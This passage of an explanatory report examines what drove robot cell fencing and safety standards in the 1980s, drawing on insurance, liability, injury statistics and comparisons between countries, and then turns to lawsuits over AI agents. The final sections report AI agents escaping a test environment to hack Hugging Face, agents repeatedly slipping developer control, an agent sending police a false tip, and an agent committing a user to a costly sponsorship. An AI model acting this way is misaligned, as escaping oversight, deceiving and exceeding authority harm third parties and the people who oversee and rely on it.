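The engineers' visits are the strongest part of the case that insurers drove the change. They could have been especially useful at a company like the die-casting supplier, which had designed its own robot cell.

How much the insurer gained from this work depended on how it priced the policy. If premiums followed injuries perfectly, the employer would keep all the savings from a safer plant. The insurer profited from fewer claims only until the premium fell to match, or at firms whose premiums did not fully reflect their injury records. It therefore had a direct reason to advise smaller firms, whose premiums were least affected by experience rating, but those premiums were too small to pay for many visits.

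Insurers also used safety advice to win customers. According to OTA, state regulation had generally prevented them from competing on price, so they competed on services. In 1983 about 40,000 policyholders took part in training programmes run by members of the two main insurance associations. But insurers generally did not lower an employer's rate for following their advice, so a factory that bought a gate on an engineer's recommendation had to wait for its claims to fall before its rate went down.

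### Evidence from deaths and injuries

The strongest evidence that compensation insurance prevented deaths comes from another study by Viscusi and Michael Moore (Viscusi 1989). They combined a 1982 national survey of household incomes with NIOSH's new data on workplace deaths, and examined how death rates and wages varied with compensation benefits. They estimated that death rates would have been more than 20 percent higher without workers' compensation. Given OTA's estimate of about 6,000 workplace injury deaths a year, that would mean at least 1,200 more deaths a year.

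The estimate is less certain than it sounds because every state already had a compensation system, so nobody could observe American workplaces without one. It also covers all kinds of work, and motor vehicles accounted for about a third of workplace deaths. Safer driving could therefore have saved lives even if robot cells stayed the same.

Studies of injuries gave less encouraging results. Higher benefits cost employers more, which should encourage prevention, but they may also make workers less careful or more willing to file claims. In *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, Ruser (1985) reasoned that higher benefits should therefore raise injury rates less at firms with strong experience rating, meaning that their premiums closely followed their own claims. He tested this with data from 25 American manufacturing industries. *Risk and Responsibility*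 reported that recent research had found this pattern, which suggests that experience rating made employers more careful, although injuries at those firms still rose.

OTA found little evidence in the studies available in 1985 that experience rating reduced injuries. One study found lower injury rates at large firms than at medium-sized ones, as experience rating would predict, but small firms, which generally were not experience-rated, also had low injury rates. Two others found no effect. OTA concluded that workers' compensation provided only a limited economic incentive for prevention. *Risk and Responsibility* called the evidence that compensation had improved safety "mixed at best".

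One reason may be that employers never paid for many injuries. In a 1972 survey cited by OTA, only 43 percent of people severely disabled by work injuries received compensation payments. Employers could also offset the cost of compensation by paying lower wages. If a dangerous factory had to pay more to attract workers, better injury benefits might let it pay them less. Two studies found that lower wages completely offset higher compensation costs, at least for non-union workers, which would leave the employer with no additional reason to prevent injuries.

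State regulators weakened the price signal further. *Rate Regulation, Safety Incentives, and Loss Growth in Workers' Compensation Insurance*, a study of 24 states from 1984 to 1990, found that when losses grew quickly, regulators often refused the rate increases that insurers wanted or approved smaller ones.

Experience rating can also reduce claims without reducing injuries. *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance* (Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury, 2012) makes this one of its main questions about small employers. NCCI's plan counts only 30 percent of a claim for medical costs alone, so that employers have less reason to pay the doctor themselves and leave the injury unreported. Deaths are much harder to hide, which is a reason to give Viscusi's result more weight than the injury studies. OTA also reached its conclusion four years before Viscusi's result appeared.

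### Recovering the money from the maker

A compensation insurer could also put pressure on robot makers by recovering what it had paid. In *Third Party Claims in Workers' Compensation*, Bernstein (1977) estimated that about 31,500 work injuries a year led to claims against someone other than the employer, or roughly one for every fifty compensation cases. In most states, the employer or its insurer could take a share of the money the worker recovered, up to the amount it had paid. In some, it could sue the third party itself, so a robot maker might face a claim even if the worker did not want to sue.

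Under Michigan law (*MCL 418.827*), money recovered from a third party first covers legal expenses, then repays the employer or insurer for the compensation it has paid so far. The worker or family gets the rest as an advance on future compensation. If Ford had paid compensation to Williams's family, it would have been entitled to repayment from Litton's settlement, even though Litton could recover nothing from Ford.

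This arrangement gave makers more reason to design safer machines but gave employers less reason to guard them. Bernstein objected that an employer partly to blame for an injury could pass the whole cost to the maker. The defendant in *Van Hook v. Harris Corp* (1984), a Michigan Court of Appeals case about an injury on a press, made the same complaint and argued that the amount repaid to the employer should shrink in proportion to the employer's share of the fault.

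But employers could not count on full repayment. In October 1986, a tow vehicle injured Robert Piper, a Chrysler employee. According to Quimbee's summary of *Piper v. Pettibone Corp*, Chrysler paid him $278,461.81 in disability and medical benefits, but he settled with the vehicle's maker for $75,000. Even if Chrysler had received the entire settlement, it would have recovered about 27 percent of its costs.

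Bernstein generally doubted that such claims prevented accidents, but he thought they were most likely to when a maker controlled its product's design. He warned that even then the maker might limit its warranty instead of reducing the hazard.

### The liability insurance crisis

Bernstein reproduced a trade association's survey of product liability claims against makers of machinery in general from 1970 to 1975. Of the 9,148 resolved claims, companies paid 48 percent without a lawsuit, settled another 13 percent out of court, and lost only 2 percent in court. A liability insurer would have known about the claims paid without a verdict and could have charged more for a dangerous design.

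In the mid-1980s the price of liability insurance rose sharply, and some businesses could not get it at all. *Risk and Responsibility* reported that companies had withdrawn products and services ranging from vaccines to skating rinks. It described several legal changes that some people blamed, including the spread of strict liability and larger jury awards. Courts had also made more use of joint and several liability, which lets an injured person collect the full damages from any one of the responsible parties. A robot maker with money could therefore have been made to pay for mistakes made mostly by the small firm that built the cell. The chapter was not neutral, because the administration was promoting legislation to limit such liability.

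More expensive insurance encourages safer design only if a safer robot costs less to insure. If an insurer raises every machinery maker's premium by the same amount, adding an interlock doesn't reduce a maker's premium, and the maker may do better to raise prices, go without insurance or leave the business.

Many American companies left the robot business during these years, but apparently for other reasons. The *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*, a study by the Commerce Department's export bureau (BXA), found that shipments of American-made robots fell from $225.5 million in 1984 to less than $150.6 million in 1989, while imports more than doubled. The industry lost money in four of the five years from 1985 to 1989, and large companies such as Westinghouse and Cincinnati Milacron left it.

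BXA blamed low sales volumes, a slow market for factory automation and poor strategy. American makers had produced robots that were too complicated, and one had stuck with hydraulic arms while customers were switching to electric ones. Liability and insurance do not appear in the study's summary. Liability would also be a strange explanation for the shift to imports, since an injured American worker could sue the seller of a foreign robot too.

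Insurance costs may still have hurt some makers. A $10 million verdict equalled more than 4 percent of the value of the whole industry's American shipments in 1984. But there is no direct evidence that the crisis drove a robot maker out of business or led one to change a design.

### Insurers and robot cells

There is very little record of what insurers did about robots in the 1980s. A policy that required an interlocked gate, or an insurance engineer's report on a particular robot cell, would support the case that insurers drove the change, but neither has come to light. Such documents were normally private, so their absence does not show that insurers did nothing.

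It is also unclear whether any insurer helped write the 1986 edition of R15.06. Describing much later practice, Franklin says in *From The Desk of Our Safety Director* that the robot association's standards committees are open to "anyone with a direct and material interest", which could include insurers. Rocking Robots' *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* lists integrators, suppliers, researchers, users and producers among the current drafters, but not insurers.

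Insurers have given advice on robots since then. Great American Insurance Group's *Robot Safety*, an undated guide that appears to be modern, covers cell layout, lighting, warning signs, teaching and maintenance. Rough Notes, a magazine for insurance agents, recommended fences with interlocked gates instead of rails and warned that steel posts could trap a worker. Here the magazine was passing on what government investigators had learned. It attributed the advice to OSHA's evaluation of a fatal accident, and the advice closely matches what NIOSH recommended after the 1984 death in Michigan.

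The insurance press has also credited others. In Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, the head of the robot industry's association said industrial robots had been safe partly because employers followed the association's voluntary standards, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

Insurers may not have considered robots much of a threat. Carrier Management (2015) quoted an executive at a compensation insurer who expected further automation to make workplaces safer and reduce the number of claims. If insurers thought the same in the 1980s, they had little reason to charge higher premiums for robot cells, but no underwriter's opinion from that time has surfaced.

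## Testing the explanations against dates, countries and injury records

No robot maker's memo or insurer's file has turned up to show why robot cells changed, so the four explanations can only be tested indirectly. Whatever caused the change must have come before it. If lawsuits against makers were essential, countries where such lawsuits were less of a threat should have been slower to guard their robots. If the new cells protected people, injuries per robot should have fallen.

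### The order of events

Jones reprinted a Japanese labour ministry table of 11 robot accidents. The earliest death in it was in 1978, when a man was lifting a faulty part off a conveyor. He died before Robert Williams, whose death at the Ford plant led popular accounts to usually call him the first person killed by a robot.

The same table all but confirms how Kenji Urada died. It lists six accidents in 1981, the same number Fujimori gave when he wrote that Urada's was one of them. Only one of the six was fatal, and in that accident a robot crushed a man against a shaving machine.

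| Date | Event | First change it could have affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Conveyor death in Japan | Guidance of 1982 |
| January 1979 | Williams dies in Michigan | Guidance of 1982 |
| July 1981 | Urada dies in Japan | Guidance of 1982; Japan's ordinance |
| 1982 | British trade guidance; American standards work begins | British cells; American draft of 1984 |
| July 1983 | Japan's ordinance takes effect | Japanese cells |
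| August 1983 | $10 million verdict against Litton | American draft of 1984 |
| 1984 | American draft standard exists | NIOSH's alert |
| July 1984 | Die-casting operator dies in Michigan | New fence at the same plant |
| December 1984 | NIOSH's alert | Final American standard |
| Mid-1980s | Liability insurance prices jump | Final American standard |
| June 1986 | First edition of R15.06 | New American cells |
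| September 1987 | OSHA's guidelines | American cells |
| December 1989 | Litton finally loses its claim against Ford | R15.06 of 1992 |
| 1999 | R15.06 sets a minimum for existing cells | Old American cells |

The verdict came too late to start the American committee's work or to influence the British guidance or Japan's ordinance, but it could have influenced the American draft. NIOSH's alert came later, in time for the final text. The rule on old cells came in 1999, after everything else in the table, so the dates don't rule out any of the earlier events as a cause.

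The general threat of being sued is harder to test because it was there all along. CDC (1985) dated the first American use of an industrial robot to 1961, and section 402A followed four years later, yet a Michigan employer still thought waist-high rails were enough in 1984. Neither the threat of lawsuits nor the cost of stoppages, which is just as old, can by itself explain why fences went up when they did. The number of robots did change, and CDC said it had risen most since the late 1970s. More robots meant more jams, more injuries and more possible plaintiffs, and gave agencies and insurers more reason to take an interest. This growth alone could have set off all four mechanisms at about the same time.

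The NIOSH team may have had a report of Williams's death when they called the 1984 death the first in the United States. Jones cited a July 1983 magazine article for five deaths worldwide, four of them in Japan, and Sanderson and colleagues had used the same article for their Japanese cases. If the fifth death was Williams's, the team may have seen it there, but this is unconfirmed. NIOSH's view has since changed, and *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne 2023), a NIOSH study, dates the first American robot death to 1979.

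### Four countries with different courts

Most American states had strict product liability by the time robots became common. Britain's strict liability statute took effect in 1988, Sweden's in 1993 and Japan's in 1995. Before then, workers in those countries could sue a maker for negligence, but few makers there are likely to have feared awards as large as American ones. There is no known count of how often workers sued.

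Britain, Japan and West Germany all had guidance or rules on robot safety by 1984, two years before the first American standard. On paper, then, the United States was if anything slightly behind, even though manufacturers had the most to fear from juries there.

It is less certain what guards factories actually used. By the end of Jones's study, four of his six British factories had fences with interlocked gates around the robots he examined, although one had put up its fencing only late in the study. In Sweden, many robots apparently had no guard. Jones summarised a 1985 paper by Carlsson, a Swedish researcher, who found that the most common cause of injury was adjusting material by hand near an unscreened arm. Another survey recorded 24 dangerous incidents at eight Swedish workplaces in 14 days, and in some of them the safety barrier stood within the robot's reach. The layout at the Michigan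 die-casting plant had the same kind of mistake. Nobody seems to have counted fences across the four countries, so a comparison of actual robot cells relies on a handful of factories.

Robot designs also crossed borders. Kawasaki built robots to American designs, and an American maker that improved its controls because it feared a Michigan jury would probably have sold the same controls abroad. Comparing countries is therefore a fairer test for fences, which the user or installer built on the spot, than for slow teaching speeds or duplicate stopping circuits. Guidance recommending fences spread where makers had little to fear from strict liability, but liability may still have improved the arm and its controls everywhere.

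American-style product liability was probably unnecessary for fenced cells. But every country in the comparison had some legal pressure, so the comparison can't show whether industry needed any. British law required factories to guard dangerous machinery and let workers sue their employers, and Japan wrote a rule specifically for robots. Either could have had the same effect as lawsuits against makers in the United States, if those lawsuits had any effect.

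### Injuries and the number of robots

A count of injuries says little about danger unless someone also knows how many robots there were, and preferably how many hours people spent near them. The surviving records fall into two groups:

| Record | Count | Robots behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1976 to mid-1978 | 15 accidents | About 270 |
| Sweden, 1979–1981 | 29 accidents | About 970, judging by the published rate |
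| Japan, 1978 to mid-1982 | 11 accidents, 2 of them fatal | 4,341 at the end |
| United States, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | Unknown |
| Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 compensation claims | Unknown |
| United States, 2015–2022 | 77 severe accidents | Unknown |

The records that allow injury rates to be calculated stop in 1982, and the others start in 1992. The first American standard, the NIOSH alert and OSHA's guidelines all appeared in the decade between, so no series shows injury rates both before and after they were introduced.

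The often-quoted Swedish figure of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977 comes from a questionnaire to 21 branches of the metalworkers' union. The branches reported seven accidents in 1976, seven in 1977 and one in the first half of 1978. The later Swedish study found about one accident a year for every 100 robots. If both figures are right, the rate fell by more than half within a few years, before any American verdict or alert. But by the later study's own account, its data were incomplete and its figure was a substantial underestimate, so some or all of the apparent fall may be due to undercounting.

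The Japanese figures are probably a much worse measure of injuries than the Swedish ones. The Japanese plants reported six accidents among 4,341 robots in 1981, or about one for every 720 robots, which would make their robots 18 times safer than Sweden's. But two of the 11 accidents they recorded in total were fatal, compared with one death among the 1,076 claims in Ohio. A share that high almost certainly means the plants left out most cuts and bruises. They also reported 37 near misses, 33 of them from the last year and a half. The growing number of robots explains some of this increase, but people may also have forgotten earlier near misses.

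Deaths are harder to miss, but the death rate depends heavily on which robots are counted. The Japanese plants had two deaths over four and a half years, during which they accumulated at most 19,500 robot-years (one robot in place for one year), so the rate was at least one death per 9,800 robot-years. If those were the only such deaths in Japan, however, the rate should be calculated over all of the country's roughly 31,900 robots, and the minimum falls to one per 72,000 robot-years.

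Sales figures allow a rough estimate of the American death rate. *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* put American sales in 1998 at 10,900 robots. The International Federation of Robotics (2017), the industry's statistical body, estimates the number in use by assuming that each robot lasts 12 years. If sales had been 10,900 every year, about 131,000 robots would have been in use. Layne counted nine deaths from 1998 to 2002, or one per 73,000 robot-years. On these rough figures, the American death rate around 2000 was either about a seventh of Japan's around 1980 or about the same.

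Layne's count also needs checking, because NIOSH had earlier given a higher one. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reported 61 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a period two years longer. Layne searched descriptions of workplace deaths for words such as "robot", then read each one and kept only cases in which a robot was clearly involved. The earlier figure may have included unchecked matches, though this is unconfirmed. Keyword searches can pick up deaths that robots didn't cause. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot", for example, include an employee who died of natural causes in 2023. Layne's 41 is the better-documented figure, but he thought it was probably too low, because some descriptions would not have mentioned the robot.

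The number of deaths hardly varied, with seven to nine in each period of five or six years. Meanwhile, sales roughly doubled, to 22,414 robots in 2012 (International Federation of Robotics, *World Robotics 2013*, 2013), so deaths per robot probably fell. The comparison is rough because the International Federation of Robotics (2025) had only North American totals before 2011, with no separate figures for the United States. Any fall also came after fenced cells had become usual, so it would be better evidence that later improvements reduced deaths than that the original fences did.

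Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found a clearer decline. Annual claims fell by 51 percent over the period, and claims for injuries that kept someone off work for eight days or more fell by 61 percent. They suggested that newer robot safety standards had helped. That is plausible, but a drop in factory jobs or in injury claims of all kinds could also explain the decline, and the pandemic closed many factories in 2020, the last year of the data. The claims also cover much more than injuries from moving robot arms. About a fifth were for strains and similar injuries, and in 202 cases the robot had no power.

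The Ohio costs suggest that compensation insurers had too little at stake to lead the redesign of robot cells. All 1,076 claims cost $8.3 million, less than the jury awarded over Williams alone. The state system insures about two-thirds of Ohio's workers, and robot injuries cost it an average of $415,000 a year. Some large employers insure themselves, so that figure may leave out some of the biggest robot users, and costs in the 1980s may have been different.

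Other counts depend just as heavily on what they include. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in eight years of OSHA's severe injury reports, or about ten a year. Ohio alone averaged eight of the longer absences a year. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019 and cited a finding that the country had more than twice as many as other developed countries. But South Korea uses an unusually large number of robots, so its robots may be no more dangerous than those in other countries.

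### Who still gets hurt

People still die while repairing robots and clearing faults. Maintenance was under way in at least 24 of the 41 deaths Layne identified. The task was specified in the descriptions of 17 of these deaths, and in 12 of those 17 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The robot was moving under its own power in 32 of the 41 deaths.

Some later cases closely resemble the early ones. In an American case from the late 1990s, a robotic platform struck and killed a worker after someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, much as the man on the Japanese conveyor had died after a part tripped a switch. In a later case in Washington state, a worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it started again and crushed him.

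The early Swedish injuries fit this pattern better than the American summary suggested. Sanderson and colleagues wrote that 14 of the 36 injuries happened during normal operation. In the Swedish table that Jones reprinted, those 14 happened while someone was making an adjustment during operation. Another 15 happened during repair, programming and similar work, so a person was intervening in 29 of the 36 cases.

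A high share of maintenance deaths could mean that fences worked or that they made no difference. A fence keeps out people who have no reason to enter, so if it works perfectly, nearly all the remaining victims will be people who had to go in. But the share would also be high if fences had made no difference, because it was already high in Sweden before 1984. The descriptions do not settle which is true, because only ten of Layne's 41 mention a cell, cage or curtain, and in more than half of the Ohio claims the reviewers could not tell whether the robot had a cage.

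The pattern shows the limits of fences. Someone who has opened the gate to clear a jam depends on the interlock, the lockout procedure and nobody restarting the machine. A robot that jams less often, or that a technician can diagnose from outside, gives people fewer reasons to go in. Makers and production engineers had commercial reasons to want both improvements, which is a point in favour of the industry explanation, but those reasons have not been enough to end these deaths.

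### When several causes work together

The American standard connects the four explanations, which have so far been presented as rivals. Industry wrote the standard, NIOSH investigators cited its draft, OSHA's inspectors could use it, and Helen Payne relied on it in court. OSHA also relies on the robot association's technical reports, according to EHS Today, a workplace-safety magazine.

These influences are hard to separate even at one factory, as the die-casting plant's new six-foot fence shows. Sanderson and colleagues, drawing on industry's draft, wrote that a six-foot chain-link fence with an interlocked gate might be necessary around more dangerous robots. The plant's managers could have got the idea from the draft, the state's inspectors or a fencing catalogue.

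When causes reinforce each other, there may be no correct way to divide the credit between them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a published standard alone would lead 20 factories in 100 to fence their robots, the threat of a penalty or lawsuit alone would lead 10, and both together would lead 60. Removing the standard would then leave 50 fewer factories with fences, and removing the threat would leave 40 fewer. Those losses add up to 90, although only 60 factories had fences.

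The record suggests that the standard and the outside pressure had different effects. The standard described a safe robot cell, which neither the Williams verdict nor the general duty clause did. Such a description can still go unused, as the British guidance apparently did at most of Jones's factories. The American standard would probably have existed without the verdict, but it is much less clear how many factories would have followed it.

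### Records that could separate the explanations

The most useful documents would be the American committee's drafts and minutes from 1982 to 1986. If a draft from before August 1983 already included the interlocked gates and slow teaching speeds, the verdict was not the reason for including them. If they appeared only afterwards, the minutes might show whether anyone mentioned Litton. Comparing the 1984 draft with the final text would test the influence of NIOSH's alert in the same way.

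The best evidence about the arm itself would be makers' engineering change orders, which record when a design changed and usually why. The trial exhibits in the Williams case might show which safeguard the jury thought was missing. Insurers' inspection reports and underwriting manuals could show whether insurers ever charged less for a fenced cell. The July 1983 magazine article should show whether the fifth death was Williams's. Investigators' reports on later American deaths are easier to find, because NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* directs readers to a public archive of them.

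Dated plant drawings and purchase orders for fencing would allow a better comparison of countries. A car maker with factories in Michigan and Britain used similar robots in both places but faced different courts, so a difference in when it installed fences would be hard to explain by engineering alone.

Some of the injury data for the missing decade may still exist. In 1985 Sanderson and colleagues wrote that NIOSH was setting up a robot accident surveillance programme with state and federal safety agencies. Its files, if they survive, would cover the years when the fences were going up. For later years, researchers could match Ohio's claims to the number of robots at each employer. They would also need a consistent way to classify robot injuries, a gap that NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* identified. According to Layne, the Bureau of Labor Statistics is considering separate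 codes for robots, which would let future researchers find cases without keyword searches.

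## Suing over harm done by AI agents

The documents that would show whether a lawsuit ever led to a change in a robot may no longer exist, but the evidence in lawsuits over AI agents is more recent. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. At least two other suits in San Francisco concern the attack.

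### What a plaintiff has in an agent case

The argument for relying on lawsuits is that an AI agent has a known maker, leaves a record of what it did, and could have had a safer design.

OpenAI made the Hugging Face agents and can change a model everywhere it runs that model, whereas a robot maker could easily improve only its new robots. But the agents were harder to trace than a robot, which carries its maker's nameplate. OpenAI did not realise that it was responsible until nearly a week after the break-in, when Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*). Someone whose server is attacked by an unknown agent may have to wait for a developer to search its own records to find out whose agent it was.

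An agent's logs can be very good evidence. Michael Payne's estate lost its suit against ABB partly because it could not show what the robot had done. An agent's log can list the instructions it received, the tools it used and the results. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility that uses this log as the main evidence. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched old logs and found that one of its research agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police had marked the tip as spam.

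But the developer holds the logs and may not want to share them. The Next Web reported in *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* that fifteen state attorneys general have demanded OpenAI's records of the July incident. California alleges that its subpoenas produced mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages. A plaintiff whose suit survives the early stages can ask a judge to order the developer to hand over more.

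Safer designs also existed, at least in part. OpenAI's released models have safeguards against hacking, but the company ran these tests with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, as it explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A plaintiff would therefore probably ask for a better-sealed test environment and closer monitoring. Sealing the environment may have been hard, because the agents used a previously unknown security flaw. The argument for closer monitoring is easier to make, since California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack.

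### American law in December 2026

Strict product liability applies to products, which the American Law Institute's 1998 text defines as "tangible personal property" (discussed in *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang, 2026). The text lets courts treat some other things, such as electricity, as products by analogy. Whether software qualifies is still unsettled.

The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with a chatbot. The company argued that its app was software and not a tangible good, but on 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the product liability claim (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). The judge treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design rather than in the ideas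 expressed in its conversations (Winston & Strawn, *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?*, 2025). This should help people who sue over agents, because deleting a file or sending a payment is hard to describe as expressing an idea.

But the ruling only let the suit continue, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it, as scenarica notes in *The Warning Label*. Other courts can rule differently.

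More chatbot cases are reaching the courts. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI that include claims of strict liability, negligence and failure to warn (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). The June complaint *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2026) makes the same kinds of claim and also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. OpenAI failed to end or pause a federal suit by the family of a man who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Eight states have also sued OpenAI, accusing it of harming the public with dangerous medical advice and other guidance (Farrell, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, 2026).

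These suits resemble the Williams case, in which a family blamed a machine's maker for a death. The suits over the Hugging Face attack differ because Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in any of them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 for breaking California's computer-crime law and wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). On 12 November, four other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) lists agents that tried to hack a university library, entered an Australian government health database and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Four days later, California sued OpenAI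 for unfair competition and public nuisance, an old claim against activities that endanger the community.

OpenAI called the LASST suit "completely without merit" and told California that it was being singled out for a problem other major AI companies share.

A court order could do more for safety than the Williams verdict did, because a judge can specify what the company has to change. But it would bind only the defendants, and the judge would need enough technical help to tell an effective safeguard from a token one.

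Since 1 January 2026, California has barred any company or person that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, including who was at fault.

Congress is considering further liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. A year later, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags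 AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

### The European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, replacing rules from 1985, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A company that develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand counts as a manufacturer and is liable for defects without proof of fault, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). It cannot use its terms of service against the victim.

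The directive covers bodily injury, psychological harm and the destruction of data that people do not use for work. It leaves out money that an agent wrongly spends. JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear such losses themselves.

The directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face. It compensates only individuals, and the agents came from an internal test, not a product on the market. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made fault easier to prove in other claims over AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

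In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, who compared AI to an exploding phone charger and wanted a law that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, explained that since August the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from AI companies and fine them under that act. Such fines might deter companies but would not compensate victims.

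### Losses of money and data

The early robot suits were over people being crushed, and courts have awarded damages for physical injuries for centuries. AI agents mostly cause people to lose money or data. Yao describes a case in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

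Under the economic loss rule, an American who loses only money through a stranger's carelessness usually cannot recover it in a negligence suit. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near Los Angeles had lost customers after a months-long gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A single accident can cause financial losses for a practically unlimited number of people, and the court saw no clear way to limit which of them could recover. An AI agent that took down a large payment service would raise the same difficulty.

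The rule also affects people who deal with the company directly. A buyer whose defective product only fails to work, or costs money without hurting anyone, generally has to rely on the contract. Someone in Heyneman's position would therefore start with the terms the seller wrote, which he accepted when he signed up for the agent.

Deleted data is a borderline case because courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property. If it does, its owner can sue over its destruction much as they could over the destruction of a physical object, but otherwise the loss is purely financial.

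A plaintiff may get around the rule by proving fraud or a special relationship with the defendant, such as a client has with an accountant. Some statutes also allow suits over financial losses. California's computer-crime law lets the owner of a hacked system claim compensation, but only if the defendant acted "knowingly and without permission". OpenAI did not know about the attack until days later. The law against blaming the AI's autonomy stops OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted alone, but a plaintiff may still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

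States can avoid the problem by suing for public nuisance or unfair competition, since they do not have to show losses of their own. But public nuisance is an uncertain tool against technology companies. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to let four school districts pursue negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, Google and other companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. A Los Angeles judge, however, upheld a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google for a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

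All this makes it less likely that anyone will pay for harm an agent causes. A developer that expects to be sued mainly over injuries has a stronger reason to stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide than to stop its agent from emptying a stranger's account.

### Foreseeing and reproducing an agent's act

In a negligence suit, the plaintiff must show that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. An early industrial robot repeated its program, so an engineer could work out where the arm would go, even if a signal might start it at a bad moment. An AI agent chooses its own steps, and neither its developer nor its user can predict them all. Yao argues that foreseeability could therefore become a fiction that courts apply after the fact.

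California has to deal with this problem in its complaint. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", but in the next paragraph it says OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". Both statements can be true if the court asks only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. OpenAI may not have been able to predict which website its agents would attack, but it was testing their hacking abilities and had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and each incident makes it harder to argue that the next was unforeseeable.

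Yao accepts that courts could look at foreseeability in this general way, but objects that this only helps to show that somebody had a duty of care, not how to divide the blame when several parties had one.

It can also be hard to prove that an agent was defective. Language models generate text partly at random, and what an agent does next depends on the files and web pages it has just read, so the same instruction may never produce the same mistake again. A plaintiff's expert could run the task many times to see whether the mistake recurs.

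Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent deletes files it should have kept in 12 of 1,000 trials. With an added step that asks a person to confirm each deletion, it does so in 1 of 1,000. The added step is a safer alternative design, and it would have prevented:

(12 − 1) ÷ 12 ≈ 92 percent of the wrongful deletions

A civil plaintiff generally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, so this could be enough to show that the missing step caused a particular loss. If the safer version had still deleted the wrong files in 7 of 1,000 trials, it would have prevented only 5 of every 12 wrong deletions, or about 42 percent. The design might still be defective, but the plaintiff would need other evidence, such as the log, to show that the defect caused the loss.

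In one respect, this is better evidence than Helen Payne had, because nobody could safely rerun a fatal accident a thousand times. But the expert needs the same version of the model and a copy of the files the agent was working on. Developers often replace their models, so a court may have to order them to keep an old one. Under the new EU directive, if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a claimant who shows that one is likely can have the court presume it.

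### An agent that deletes a hospital's scans

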